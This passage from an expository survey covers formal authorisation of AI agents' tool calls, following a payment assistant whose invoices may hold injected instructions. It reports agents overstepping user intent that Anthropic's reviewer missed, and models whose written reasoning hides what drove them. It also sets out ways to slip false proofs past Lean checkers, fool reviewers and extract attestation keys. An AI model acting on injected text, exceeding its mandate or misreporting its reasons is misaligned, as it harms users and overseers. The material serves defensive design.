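Their algorithm works backwards from the request. When it reaches a condition, it looks for a fact that satisfies it. It can also assume the condition and add it to a list of missing facts, if the condition is of a kind that the user of the tool has allowed it to assume. For the Acme payment, the search would go roughly like this:

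```
wanted: pay(Acme, 480)

Assistant says pay(Acme, 480)    found
480 <= 500                       true
1300 + 480 <= 2000               true
approved(Acme)                   not found, so assume it

missing: approved(Acme)
```

The published algorithm leaves out arithmetic, but Becker and Nanz describe how to include it. For a payment of 900 euros, the search would find no answer, because no credential can make 900 less than 500. The assistant would then have no reason to ask the finance office for help.

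In one of Becker and Nanz's examples, an employee called Alice can't open a work group's folder because she forgot to show that she belongs to the group. Their algorithm finds that either proof of membership or proof that she is a manager would be enough, and a program can turn this into a sentence for her. The algorithm leaves out answers that merely add unnecessary facts to a shorter one, because otherwise the list would never end.

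Delegation can still make the search endless. If anyone who can read a file may pass that right on, Alice could get access from someone with the right, or from someone who got it from someone else, and so on. A tool can show the simplest answers first or limit the number of missing facts. Becker and Nanz also give a test that identifies many policies for which the search always finishes.

The same method can find mistakes in a policy. In a health-record example, patients aren't supposed to read their own psychiatric notes without professional guidance. Becker and Nanz ask what would let a patient do so. The search finds two ways: someone reclassifies psychiatric notes as non-sensitive, or the patient is also a certified psychiatrist and has consented to being treated by herself. The administrator may or may not object to the second. Because the search finished, the policy has no other loopholes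 of this kind.

Abduction could also reduce the number of failed attempts by agents. The client in the 2002 web system discovered missing facts one failure at a time. *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering* (Becker, Mackay and Dillaway, 2009) presents a method that first computes a description of all the missing credentials, then collects them in a single pass without returning to the server that guards the resource.

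### How much a refusal should reveal

An explanation can reveal things the policy's owner wants to keep secret. Suppose the finance office has frozen Acme because it suspects fraud. If the bank explains this to the assistant, and the assistant follows instructions in Acme's invoices, Acme may soon find out about the investigation.

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) addresses this problem with a system called Know. It represents a policy as a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions ending in "allow" or "deny". Each route to "allow" is a set of conditions that would get the user in. Know uses cost functions to help choose which set to suggest, since waiting until the office opens, for example, is easier than becoming a manager. A second policy, called a meta-policy, controls what the feedback may reveal. It could let the bank tell the assistant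 about a missing approval but not about a fraud investigation.

Becker and Nanz point out that Know handles only policies built from plain yes-or-no conditions. Their own method covers rules about any person or file, and it can filter its answers in a similar way or omit certain conditions from every answer. Neither method hides everything, because a requester can try different credentials and see which requests succeed.

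The bank could send Ana the full reason for a refusal and tell the assistant only that the request was refused. Zhu and Wang recommend something similar for the tool-call forms in their system, because an attacker could use detailed error messages to work out how to get a bad call accepted. But without those details, an honest assistant can't fix the problem by itself.

### Proofs as log entries

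If a payment goes through with a proof, the bank can keep the proof, as Lampson and colleagues suggested for their derivations. Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, designed a system around this idea. Applications reach a resource only through a small trusted program, which they call a kernel, and every request must come with a proof. The kernel does four things:

1. It writes the proof to a log.
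2. It carries out the operation.
3. It signs a statement of what it did and what the result was.
4. It adds that statement to the log and returns it to the application as a receipt.

An auditor can then check the reasoning behind a payment again without trusting the software that produced it.

The log also helps with faulty rules. In an example from Vaughan and colleagues, an administrator mistakenly writes a rule that lets anyone who may read and append to a file also change its existing contents. The kernel will accept proofs that use this rule, but anyone who exploits it leaves a proof in the log that refers to it, so an auditor can find every access that depended on it.

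Working out who was responsible takes more care, because a proof can contain signatures it doesn't need. Suppose the log entry for the Acme payment includes one clerk Ben's signed approval of Acme and another clerk Carla's signed approval of a different supplier, Globex. The proof establishes both approvals but uses only Ben's. Vaughan and colleagues remove such unneeded steps with a procedure called normalization, which simplifies a proof step by step until it can't be simplified further. They proved that in their logic, normalization always finishes and gives the same result whatever the order of the steps. Here it removes Carla's signature and keeps Ben's, which shows that the payment depended on Ben's approval. Carla's signature may still be worth investigating, since it could mean that the assistant is malfunctioning.

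Responsibility in this narrow sense doesn't imply fault. The proof shows that the payment relied on Ben's signature, but someone may have stolen his key or deceived him with a forged company registration.

The log would normally contain nothing about the refused Acme payment, because no valid proof reached the kernel. Vaughan and colleagues suggest that recording failed attempts could also help administrators. They left practical questions open, including how large the proofs would get, how to deal with expired or revoked signatures, and what tools people would need to search the logs.

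Few people would want to read the sixteen lines of the Acme derivation. Becker and Nanz describe how a program could turn a proof into a sentence by giving each kind of fact a fixed wording. For Acme, the program might produce "The bank paid because Ana's rule allows up to 500 euros and the finance office approved Acme." A hijacked assistant can't influence this wording. If a language model wrote the summary instead, someone would have to check that it matched the proof.

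### Why an agent's reasons are not evidence

Agents often explain their calls without being asked, and the explanations tend to sound sensible, but they may leave out what led the model to make the call. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models may have different rates. But if hidden text in an invoice redirected Ana's assistant, the bank couldn't count on the assistant's explanation to mention it.

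A convincing explanation can also mislead whoever reviews the call, including another model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Auto Mode, the reviewer Tether was compared with. Auto Mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the tool results. Anthropic removes the comments so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved something similar.

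Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the agent's comments and the results, but this made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer caught the most such actions when it saw only the tool calls, but without the user's messages it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Even with this design, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. A signed rule such as Ana's is harder to misread in this way.

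### Claims that a server can check

In Zhu and Wang's system, from July 2026, the model fills in a form for each call that also covers the largest amount, the risk and any untrusted material the model has read. The server checks these claims against the call and its own records, including the user's request. Free-text summaries don't affect the decision.

The check has three possible outcomes. "Allow" means that the claims match the facts and the tool isn't high-risk. "Review" sends the call to a person, and "deny" stops it. In the case of Ana's assistant, the server might respond as follows:

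| Claim about the 480-euro payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At most 480 euros, everything else correct | Allow, or review if payments count as high-risk |
| At most 450 euros | Deny, because the call exceeds the claim |
| At most 600 euros | Deny, because the claim exceeds Ana's limit of 500 |
| Correct, but the model reports high uncertainty | Review |
| Doesn't mention the invoice, which came from outside | Deny |

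Zhu and Wang put the outcomes in order of strictness and combine the claim check with two other checks, one of the agent's ordinary permissions and one of the call's effects. The strictest outcome wins:

```
allow < review < deny

final decision = strictest of (permissions, claims, effects)
```

If the agent's permissions don't cover a call, the result is "deny", however good the explanation is. An explanation can therefore make a decision stricter but never more lenient. If a person reviews and approves a call, the system must load the current facts and decide again before acting.

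The main test used 136 scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. Zhu and Wang compared the full system with three weaker versions:

| What the server requires | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---:|
| Any explanation at all | 60 |
| A correctly completed form | 55 |
| A form that matches the call's tool, target and amounts | 35 |
| A form that matches all the server's records | 0 |

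Zhu and Wang used the program's own rules to define the right answers, so the zero shows that the program follows those rules. The comparison is more informative, because it shows that requiring a well-formed explanation was hardly better than requiring any explanation, and that checking the explanation against the call alone still missed more than a third of the contradictions.

Results were weaker when real models wrote the claims. Four models each described twelve invented tasks twice. The outcome was as expected in 71 of 96 first attempts, and in 66 of 96 after the models received feedback and tried again. When Zhu and Wang gave the models deliberately faulty explanations to repair, 19 of 32 attempts succeeded. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B got all 24 of their first attempts right, while Nemotron 3 Nano 30B got 7 right and often failed to produce a readable form. DeepSeek V4 Flash got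 16 right, and its other 8 failed because the service hosting it returned errors. The system didn't allow any of the calls it should have denied.

It's less clear what the claims add. The server already has the facts it needs, so it could check the call against them directly, as a policy engine would. In another test, based on a public set of attacks on banking agents, the system denied all 12 attacks because the calls didn't fit the user's task. The explanations in that test described the calls truthfully, so the server could have caught the mismatch without them. The claims can help when a model describes one action and attempts another, because that discrepancy suggests something has gone wrong even if the model's permissions cover the call.

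### Do people read before they approve?

Even the weakest version of the system would have sent all 12 of those banking attacks to a person for review, so stopping them would have depended on the reviewer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

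Testers also became less attentive with practice, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their company's money. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer. Even so, people could do much better than 13.6 percent and still approve most dangerous calls.

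The prompts in this experiment showed commands, so it didn't test whether a better explanation would have helped. Zhu and Wang, whose study had no human participants, worry that a better explanation could do harm, because a reviewer who sees that a program has verified it may trust the call more, even if the facts behind it are wrong. They recommend prominently displaying the call's limits and any failed checks, and measuring how often reviewers approve unsafe calls rather than how much they trust the system.

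People do seem to pay attention to some requests. When Anthropic's agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it's dangerous, but they must at least be reading it. Plans are also much rarer than permission prompts. Ana's company could similarly have its clerks approve only new suppliers and let the rule handle individual payments. This would work only while requests for new suppliers stayed rare. If a hijacked assistant made fifty a day, the clerks might soon approve those out of habit too.

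## What an accepted certificate rests on, and who checks it

Suppose the finance office has approved Acme, and the assistant's proof for the 480-euro payment reaches the bank. The checker accepts the proof and the money leaves the account. The bank can conclude that Ana's rules permitted the payment, and that it did what the proof showed, only if seven premises hold:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. A bug could let through a derivation with a gap in it.
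2. The bank formed the statement to be proved. An assistant that writes its own statement can choose one that is easier to prove.
3. The keys belong to the right people, and the credentials are current. A thief may hold the finance office's key, or the office may have withdrawn its approval ten minutes ago.
4. The stated facts are true. A forged company registration may have fooled the clerk who approved Acme.
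5. The payment tool behaves as its model describes. The bank may charge a fee that the model leaves out.
6. The bank executes the call it checked. The proof may be about "Acme", while the payment software looks up Acme's account number in an address book that the assistant can edit.
7. Every payment goes through the check. The assistant may also have Ana's online-banking password.

A policy engine also depends on nearly all of these, including the same keys, ledger and address book, and someone with the password can bypass it just as easily. With a proof, the bank only avoids having to trust whoever worked out that the payment was allowed. The trusted computing base therefore includes much more than the checker, including some office procedures.

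### Bugs around the proved parts

Bugs found in formally verified software give some idea of which premises fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate data across several machines. None of the bugs were in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

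A bank's proof checker would need similar connecting code to read the incoming call, fetch the month's total and pass the payment on. A mistake in that code could make the premise about facts false, or the premise that the call executed is the one checked, even if the checker itself worked correctly.

*log who watches the watchers* reports a similar result from a recent test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The test found two bugs outside the proved code. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it could crash the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

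Errors in a model are even harder for a checker to detect. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested two ways of checking proofs about models of games. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but neither detected the errors that the researchers had deliberately put into the models' rules, or theorems that referred to the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model. A checker would also accept a proof about last month's version of the bank's payment tool.

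The weak point of succinct cryptographic proofs is the set of equations that encodes the rule, often called a circuit. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: What Don't We Know?*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in such systems and found that most of the circuit faults came from missing constraints. The encoding of Ana's limit that accepted a payment of −5 euros had this kind of fault. One remedy is to prove that the equations are strong enough, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) does in Lean for the S-two proof system. A missing equation would then leave a gap in the Lean proof, but people still have to check that the Lean definitions mean what they should.

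### One broken limit can unlock the others

A statement may be vacuous even when the verifier forms it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that assumes a number is both below and above zero. No number satisfies both conditions, so Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion.

The Airlock's obligation could become empty like this during a contract, because it covers only states that satisfy the contract and match what the agent can see. Suppose the travel contract limits the total to 2,000 euros and the recorded total is 1,998, but a 5-euro fee that the model left out brings the visible total to 2,003. No state can match that total and satisfy the contract, so the obligation covers no states and is true for every call. The agent could then prove that it may book an unrated hotel or send the passport to a stranger.

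Ciliberto and colleagues prove that a contract never reaches such a state while their assumptions hold. But a single failure, even over a few euros, would remove every limit in the contract, including those unrelated to money. A host could guard against this by testing the visible record before each call and closing the contract if the record already breaks a limit. For limits like these, the test takes only a few comparisons.

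### False proofs that Lean accepted

Lean's kernel is the part that checks proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that an attacker can use a soundness bug in the kernel to produce a certified proof of "False". Any statement follows from "False", so the attacker could also prove that the bank may pay anyone any amount.

People found several such bugs in 2026, most with help from AI. *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2* and *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe the fixes. In the table, nanoda and lean4lean are other programs that check Lean proofs, and comparator is Lean's tool for judging proofs from people who may be dishonest.

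| Date of fix | Where the fault was | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel, if hostile code ran in the same process | comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | The kernel's handling of certain data types | comparator and lean4lean were affected, nanoda was not |
| 21 August | The kernel's memory of earlier comparisons | nanoda caught the false proofs |
| 21 August | The kernel's test for whether something is a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
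| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime | Kernels that don't use the runtime were not affected |

The second bug was found through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because it exploited a separate bug there. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug to them.

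*Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) notes that the August bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work. A bank that accepts proofs from agents constantly receives them from untrusted sources. Nobody was attacking the systems in Fonseca and colleagues' study with hostile proofs, so their results are weak evidence that the checker is the bank's smallest concern.

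A bank could reduce its exposure by accepting fewer kinds of proof. The Collatz exploit needed to define a new data type, and the Acme derivation doesn't. A checker that rejected proofs with new data types would have blocked that exploit, though honest agents would lose some flexibility. Appel and Felten's small checker had far fewer features that could contain bugs. The bank should also limit the checker's time and memory, because a short proof can require an enormous calculation. By default, Lean's kernel now won't compute whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes.

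### Axioms and compiled code

An attacker may not need a bug in the checker if it accepts unproved statements as extra axioms. Lean's documentation warns that an axiom can make false statements provable and that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. But Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, names three standard axioms as harmless, so a bank could accept those three and its own premises, and reject any proof that uses others.

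Some extra axioms arise because a Lean proof can save time by running a calculation as compiled code and taking the result as an axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used this method for a very large calculation. Its proof relied on Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library, as well as the kernel. The researchers showed the danger with a toy example in which outdated compiled code led Lean to accept a proof of "False". They then rechecked 382 of their 744 batches of calculations without compiled code, which was 45 to 200 times slower. They also produced a second proof in which the kernel does all the checking.

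In another example, the security company Trail of Bits used a fault in one of Lean's text-handling functions to get a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past the editor's checks (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The proof depended on trusting compiled code, and the compiled function behaved differently from its definition, though the kernel had no bug.

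Agents' proofs rarely need the shortcut of compiled calculations. The kernel can instantly confirm that 1,300 + 480 is at most 2,000, so a bank could ban the shortcut and lose almost nothing.

### What a second checker adds

With comparator, the person judging a proof writes a file containing the exact statement to be proved, and the submitter supplies only a proof. According to Reservoir, which hosts Lean packages, the judge also lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format and checks it outside the sandbox. The sandbox matters because a Lean proof is often a script, which can do anything an ordinary program can when it runs. The agent in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example sends such scripts, so a host would need similar protection.

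Comparator can also run several kernels and accept a proof only if they all do. Lean Kernel Arena, which tests Lean checkers against each other, had 36 checkers in late November 2026. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers wrongly accepted at least one, while the other 27, including the official kernel, accepted none. But many of these tests are based on known tricks, so rejecting all 97 is only weak evidence that a checker would catch tricks nobody has found yet.

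Running two checkers is safer than running one, but their mistakes aren't independent. If each missed one hostile proof in a thousand, we should expect both to miss more than one in a million. An attacker can look for a proof that fools both, as the Collatz disproof did. Checkers also share mistakes when they share code. Lean4lean had the July bug because it copied that part of the official kernel. The bank would still benefit from refusing any payment on which its checkers disagree. A bug in only one checker would then cause a refusal instead of a theft, and the bank would learn of the bug from the disagreement.

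### Who should run the checker?

The same proof can go to several verifiers, which differ in what they know and what they stand to gain:

| Who checks | What it can see | What it gains from wrongly accepting | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank, which controls the money | The balance, registered keys and actual payment, but usually not the invoice | Perhaps a small fee, against the cost of a refund | The bank, to Ana's company |
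| The operator, which supplies the assistant | The invoice and the assistant's instructions, but not the bank's ledger | More completed payments, and perhaps a commission | The operator, under its contract with Ana's company |
| An independent host | The call, the proof and whatever facts others send | Little, unless someone bribes it | The host for its machines, and others for the software and facts |
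| A later auditor | The logs, the invoice, the bank statement and any bugs found since | A contented client | The auditor for the audit, but not for the payment |

The bank is in the best position to check the premises about keys, facts and execution, since it holds the ledger and sends the money. It also has reason to be careful, because European payment law generally makes banks refund payments that their customers didn't authorize. It is less clear how such rules should apply when someone tricks a customer's own agent. The bank may refuse too many payments, since a blocked payment costs it less than a refund. It also can't tell whether Acme's invoice was for 480 euros or 408.

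The operator's position is more awkward. Suppose Ana's company rents its assistant from a firm that also turns Ana's instructions into formal rules, runs the checker and tells the bank only that a payment is allowed. The firm earns a commission from certain suppliers, so it writes the rule like this:

```
approved(r) if finance_office_approves(r)
            or in_partner_network(r)
```

The assistant pays 480 euros to a supplier that the finance office has never heard of, in the partner network. When Ana complains, the firm produces a valid proof. Ten independent kernels would all accept the proof, because the fault is in a rule that the firm wrote for itself.

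Ana's company could prevent this by signing the formal policy itself and having the bank form the statement from the signed version. The bank would then check the assistant's proof again. This second check takes little computation and doesn't require trusting the firm's software. The firm can still run its own checker to catch mistakes before they reach the bank.

Ciliberto and colleagues prefer an Airlock that neither party has to run. The parties rely on remote attestation. Roughly, a secure part of the host's processor hashes the running software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The parties compare this hash with the hash of the software they agreed on. If the two match, they know which software is running, but not whether it has bugs.

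The parties using an Airlock should care who hosts it, because the host may be able to tamper with the hardware. In the *TEE.fail* attack, published in 2025, researchers used physical access to servers to extract secret attestation keys, even from fully updated machines. A host with such a key could sign a false report about its software. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check "what runs, not who runs it", but that goes too far if the host can tamper with the hardware. A data centre with a reputation to lose is a better choice than a stranger.

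Attestation also doesn't show who is responsible if a hotel overcharges or a tool model is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties record, before work starts, who is responsible for each remaining assumption. The Airlock also logs every accepted request with its proof, and both parties can read the log.

An auditor can't stop a payment that has already been made, but if the bank keeps its proofs, the auditor can check them again after bugs in the kernel have been fixed. If a proof that passed in July fails in October, the failure may reveal a theft that nobody could have detected in July.

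### When to stop checking the checker

If a proof checker has to be verified, so does whatever verifies it. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) notes that there is no certificate for Lean's current kernel. The claim that the kernel never accepts an invalid proof covers every possible input, so no amount of testing can prove it. The paper lists three ways to gain confidence anyway: rechecking proofs with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

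Lean now comes with two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. But the program that checked the proofs about them could itself have a bug. The kernels also run on ordinary processors, which have to be trusted too.

The logic itself is a better place to stop checking. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets is consistent. Finding a contradiction there would be a major mathematical discovery, and a thief who wanted 480 euros would have easier ways to get it.

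The bank can stop checking software and hardware when it reaches components it already trusts with the same money. If its processors couldn't add correctly, its ledger would be wrong with or without proofs. The bank can also limit the loss from a bug in the checker by applying a simple rule after the check, for example that no payment by an agent may exceed 10,000 euros, even if the checker accepts the proof.

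A bank that accepts proofs from strangers can reasonably check them with two independent kernels and a list of permitted axioms. Further effort should probably go to the other premises. If a clerk changes Acme's account number because of an emailed request, a third kernel would not catch the problem, but a phone call to Acme might.

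## Obeying the policy and having the right policy

Suppose Acme's invoice is fraudulent. Acme is a real supplier that the finance office approved, but an Acme employee has invented an order for printer toner and billed Ana's company 480 euros. The assistant requests the payment and attaches a proof. Every signature is genuine, the month's total is correct, and the checker has no bugs. The bank makes exactly the payment that the proof describes, and the employee then empties Acme's account and disappears.

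Every line of the derivation is true, and the payment complied with the policy. The company still lost its money because Ana's rule covers the recipient, the amount and the month's total, but doesn't require anyone to have ordered the toner.

### Six kinds of mistake

A policy can fail the people it is meant to protect in several ways:

- **It omits a case.** Ana's rule doesn't mention orders or deliveries.
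- **It is too permissive or too strict.** A limit of 5,000 euros would expose the company to larger frauds, and a limit of 50 would block most honest invoices.
- **It mistranslates its authors.** Ana wanted the assistant to pay at most 500 euros on any one invoice. Her formal rule limits each payment instead, so the assistant could pay a 900-euro invoice in two halves.
- **It rests on a concept that no formula captures.** Ana might want the assistant to pay only reasonable prices.
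- **It goes out of date.** Acme may have changed owners since the finance office approved it.
- **It serves one party at another's cost.** The clause that approved the assistant supplier's own partner network did this.

Fixing the mistranslation requires changing the payment tool first. The call `pay("Acme", 450, "EUR")` has no invoice number, so no rule about it can express what Ana wanted.

Ana could fix the omission by having the assistant name the order that each payment is for, and adding three conditions:

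```
and ordered(order, recipient, amount)
and received(order)
and unpaid(order)
```

The purchasing department would sign the first statement, the warehouse would sign the second, and the third would come from the company's ledger. Accountants have long compared invoices with orders and delivery records in this way. The toner invoice would fail because there was no order. But the repaired rule is now too strict. The electricity bill would also fail, since nobody at the warehouse signs for electricity.

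### A compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an older case in which a program used its authority correctly but for the wrong purpose. Tymshare, a time-sharing company, let its compiler write to any file in the compiler's directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with that output.

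The operating system had checked the compiler's permission and found it valid. The problem was that the user chose the file, but the permission to write to it came from the company. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets. A user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of just a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write there.

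Ana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The invoice determines which payment the assistant requests, and the permission comes from Ana. A proof shows where the permission came from, but Ana's rule allows any request the assistant signs, whatever prompted it.

Hardy's solution suggests attaching the permission to the order. When the purchasing department buys toner, it could sign a permit to pay Acme up to 480 euros for that order, and the assistant would need this permit to pay the invoice. A forged invoice wouldn't come with a permit, so a fraudster would have to deceive the purchasing department, which knows what it ordered.

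### The argument over program verification

Computer scientists argued about the gap between obeying a specification and doing the right thing long before AI agents made payments. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, teach it and use it in other work. They said nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull.

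Proof checkers largely answer that objection, since the bank doesn't need anyone to read the assistant's proof. Another of the paper's arguments has held up better. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so someone has to translate the requirements into formal terms. That step can't itself be formal, and a proof can start only after it is done.

Smith added in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a specification describes a simplified model of the world, and a proof doesn't show that the model fits. In 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have helped if the specification omitted the moon. Similarly, Ana's rule doesn't account for the forged order.

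Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that one can prove things about an algorithm but not about what a physical machine will do when it runs a program, since predicting that takes evidence from experience. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that the article distorted the aims of verification. Their side had a good point, because a proof can be very useful without guaranteeing anything about the hardware. If the bank has a proof and a payment still goes wrong, it can rule out a mistake in the reasoning and look at the assumptions.

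Designers now often state this condition themselves. *LEANGUARD*, for instance, presents its guarantees as relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs. The argument resumed in September 2026, after the head of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised some of the company's software and that this had led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but point out that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Wayne (2026) discusses a popular specification language in *What TLA+ can and can't check* and notes that nobody can verify a property until someone has thought of it.

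### What contracts leave out

Lawyers and economists expect the parties to a contract to overlook some situations. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply legal and economic research on these gaps to instructions for AI systems. In one of their examples, designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the designers never mentioned vases.

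A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases would still walk around one. People fill gaps in a contract with shared norms, and a court can later read unstated terms into it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some equivalent, because writing a complete contract is impossible.

A proof checker applies Ana's rule exactly as written. This protects the company from an assistant that interprets the rule creatively, but it also lets the toner payment through. A capable model could notice that the company has no printers and ask someone before paying. The bank shouldn't rely on this, since a hijacked assistant wouldn't ask, but it is a reason to use a careful model even with a strict checker.

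Contracts can also specify who decides when something unforeseen happens. Policy engines usually handle such cases by refusing any action that no rule permits. This works well when a whole permission is missing. For example, the assistant can't take out a loan if nobody has written a rule allowing it. But refusing by default doesn't help when an existing permission lacks a condition it should have. The toner payment matched an existing permission, so the default refusal didn't apply.

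### Errors that leave no complaints

Too-strict policies are easier to study than too-permissive ones, because people notice when they are denied access. In *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (2008), Bauer, Garriss and Reiter used records from Grey, the system that opened office doors by phone, to look for permissions that users should have had but didn't.

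Their method searched the records for patterns. If most people who used a laboratory and its meeting room also used the machine room, someone who used only the first two might be missing a permission for the third. The system would then ask the person who could grant it, before the user was stuck at the door. On Grey's data, the method avoided 43 percent of the disruptive delays users would otherwise have faced and correctly predicted 58 percent of the policy that people intended.

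Excessive permissions would be harder to find in the same records. If a rule lets the wrong person into a room, the log shows a normal visit. Similarly, the bank's log would show the toner payment as a success until someone at Ana's company asked where the toner was.

Learning rules from an agent's past behaviour can also turn its repeated mistakes into rules. If the assistant has paid forged invoices every month, paying them looks like part of its job. AWS Greenlight drafts its rules partly from logs of earlier calls, so whoever approves those drafts should check whether the logged behaviour was right as well as common.

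### From English to formal rules

Companies increasingly ask language models to write formal policies. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in Cedar. They gave a model written requirements and compared the policies it wrote with reference policies. A solver can decide whether two Cedar policies allow exactly the same requests, so the comparison didn't depend on a handful of test cases.

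When the model wrote the policy directly, the result was equivalent to the reference in 132 of 200 cases. Their own system, AutoCedar, reached 178 with the same model. It works in stages:

1. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as the types of user and the actions they can take, and a reviewer approves or rejects each item.
2. The model turns each sentence of the requirements into a small formal condition. The reviewer sees the condition in plain English beside the original sentence.
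3. A program combines the approved conditions into a target. Part of the target says which requests the policy must allow, and the rest says which it must refuse.
4. The model writes the policy. If a solver finds that the policy misses the target, it returns an example and tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

The reviewer can be a person or another model. The difference between AutoCedar and direct generation was larger in a test with 316 requests based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management:

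| | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policies equivalent to the reference, out of 200 | 132 | 178 |
| Requests that the vocabulary could express, out of 316 | 253 | 270 |
| Expressible requests decided correctly | 109 | 268 |

In a separate test, the researchers supplied a finished formal target for each of 221 tasks, and AutoCedar met every one. Writing policy code for a fixed target therefore seems to be largely solved, at least on tasks like these. The remaining errors come mostly from deciding what the target should be. (Some of the 22 mismatches may not be errors at all, because requirements can leave cases open.)

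A mistake in the vocabulary can make a policy too permissive. Suppose a musician wants members of her band to be able to download her album. A model could give every user a role and let anyone with the role "band member" download it, but that would include members of every other band. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, because all the later checks use the same vocabulary. In AutoCedar's actual run, the model avoided the problem by linking the album to a particular band.

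AutoCedar also doesn't check actions that the requirements never mention. Cedar refuses these by default, but if the model adds a rule that permits one, the target won't reject it.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Cedar for agents that work with medical records. They started from 88 written rules, of which earlier researchers had coded 23 by hand. One model wrote Cedar policies and another reviewed them, while ordinary software checked for syntax errors and contradictions. They then replayed recorded runs to see which the policies would have blocked.

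The policies blocked all 99 hostile runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which it tried to. Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as a sign that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-written code did. They may be right, but a policy that refused every change would have had a slightly higher overall block rate. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and get confirmation before it writes anything, and the recorded agents seem to have done neither. The test doesn't show whether agents could do useful work under these policies. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

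### What AWS's 99 percent measures

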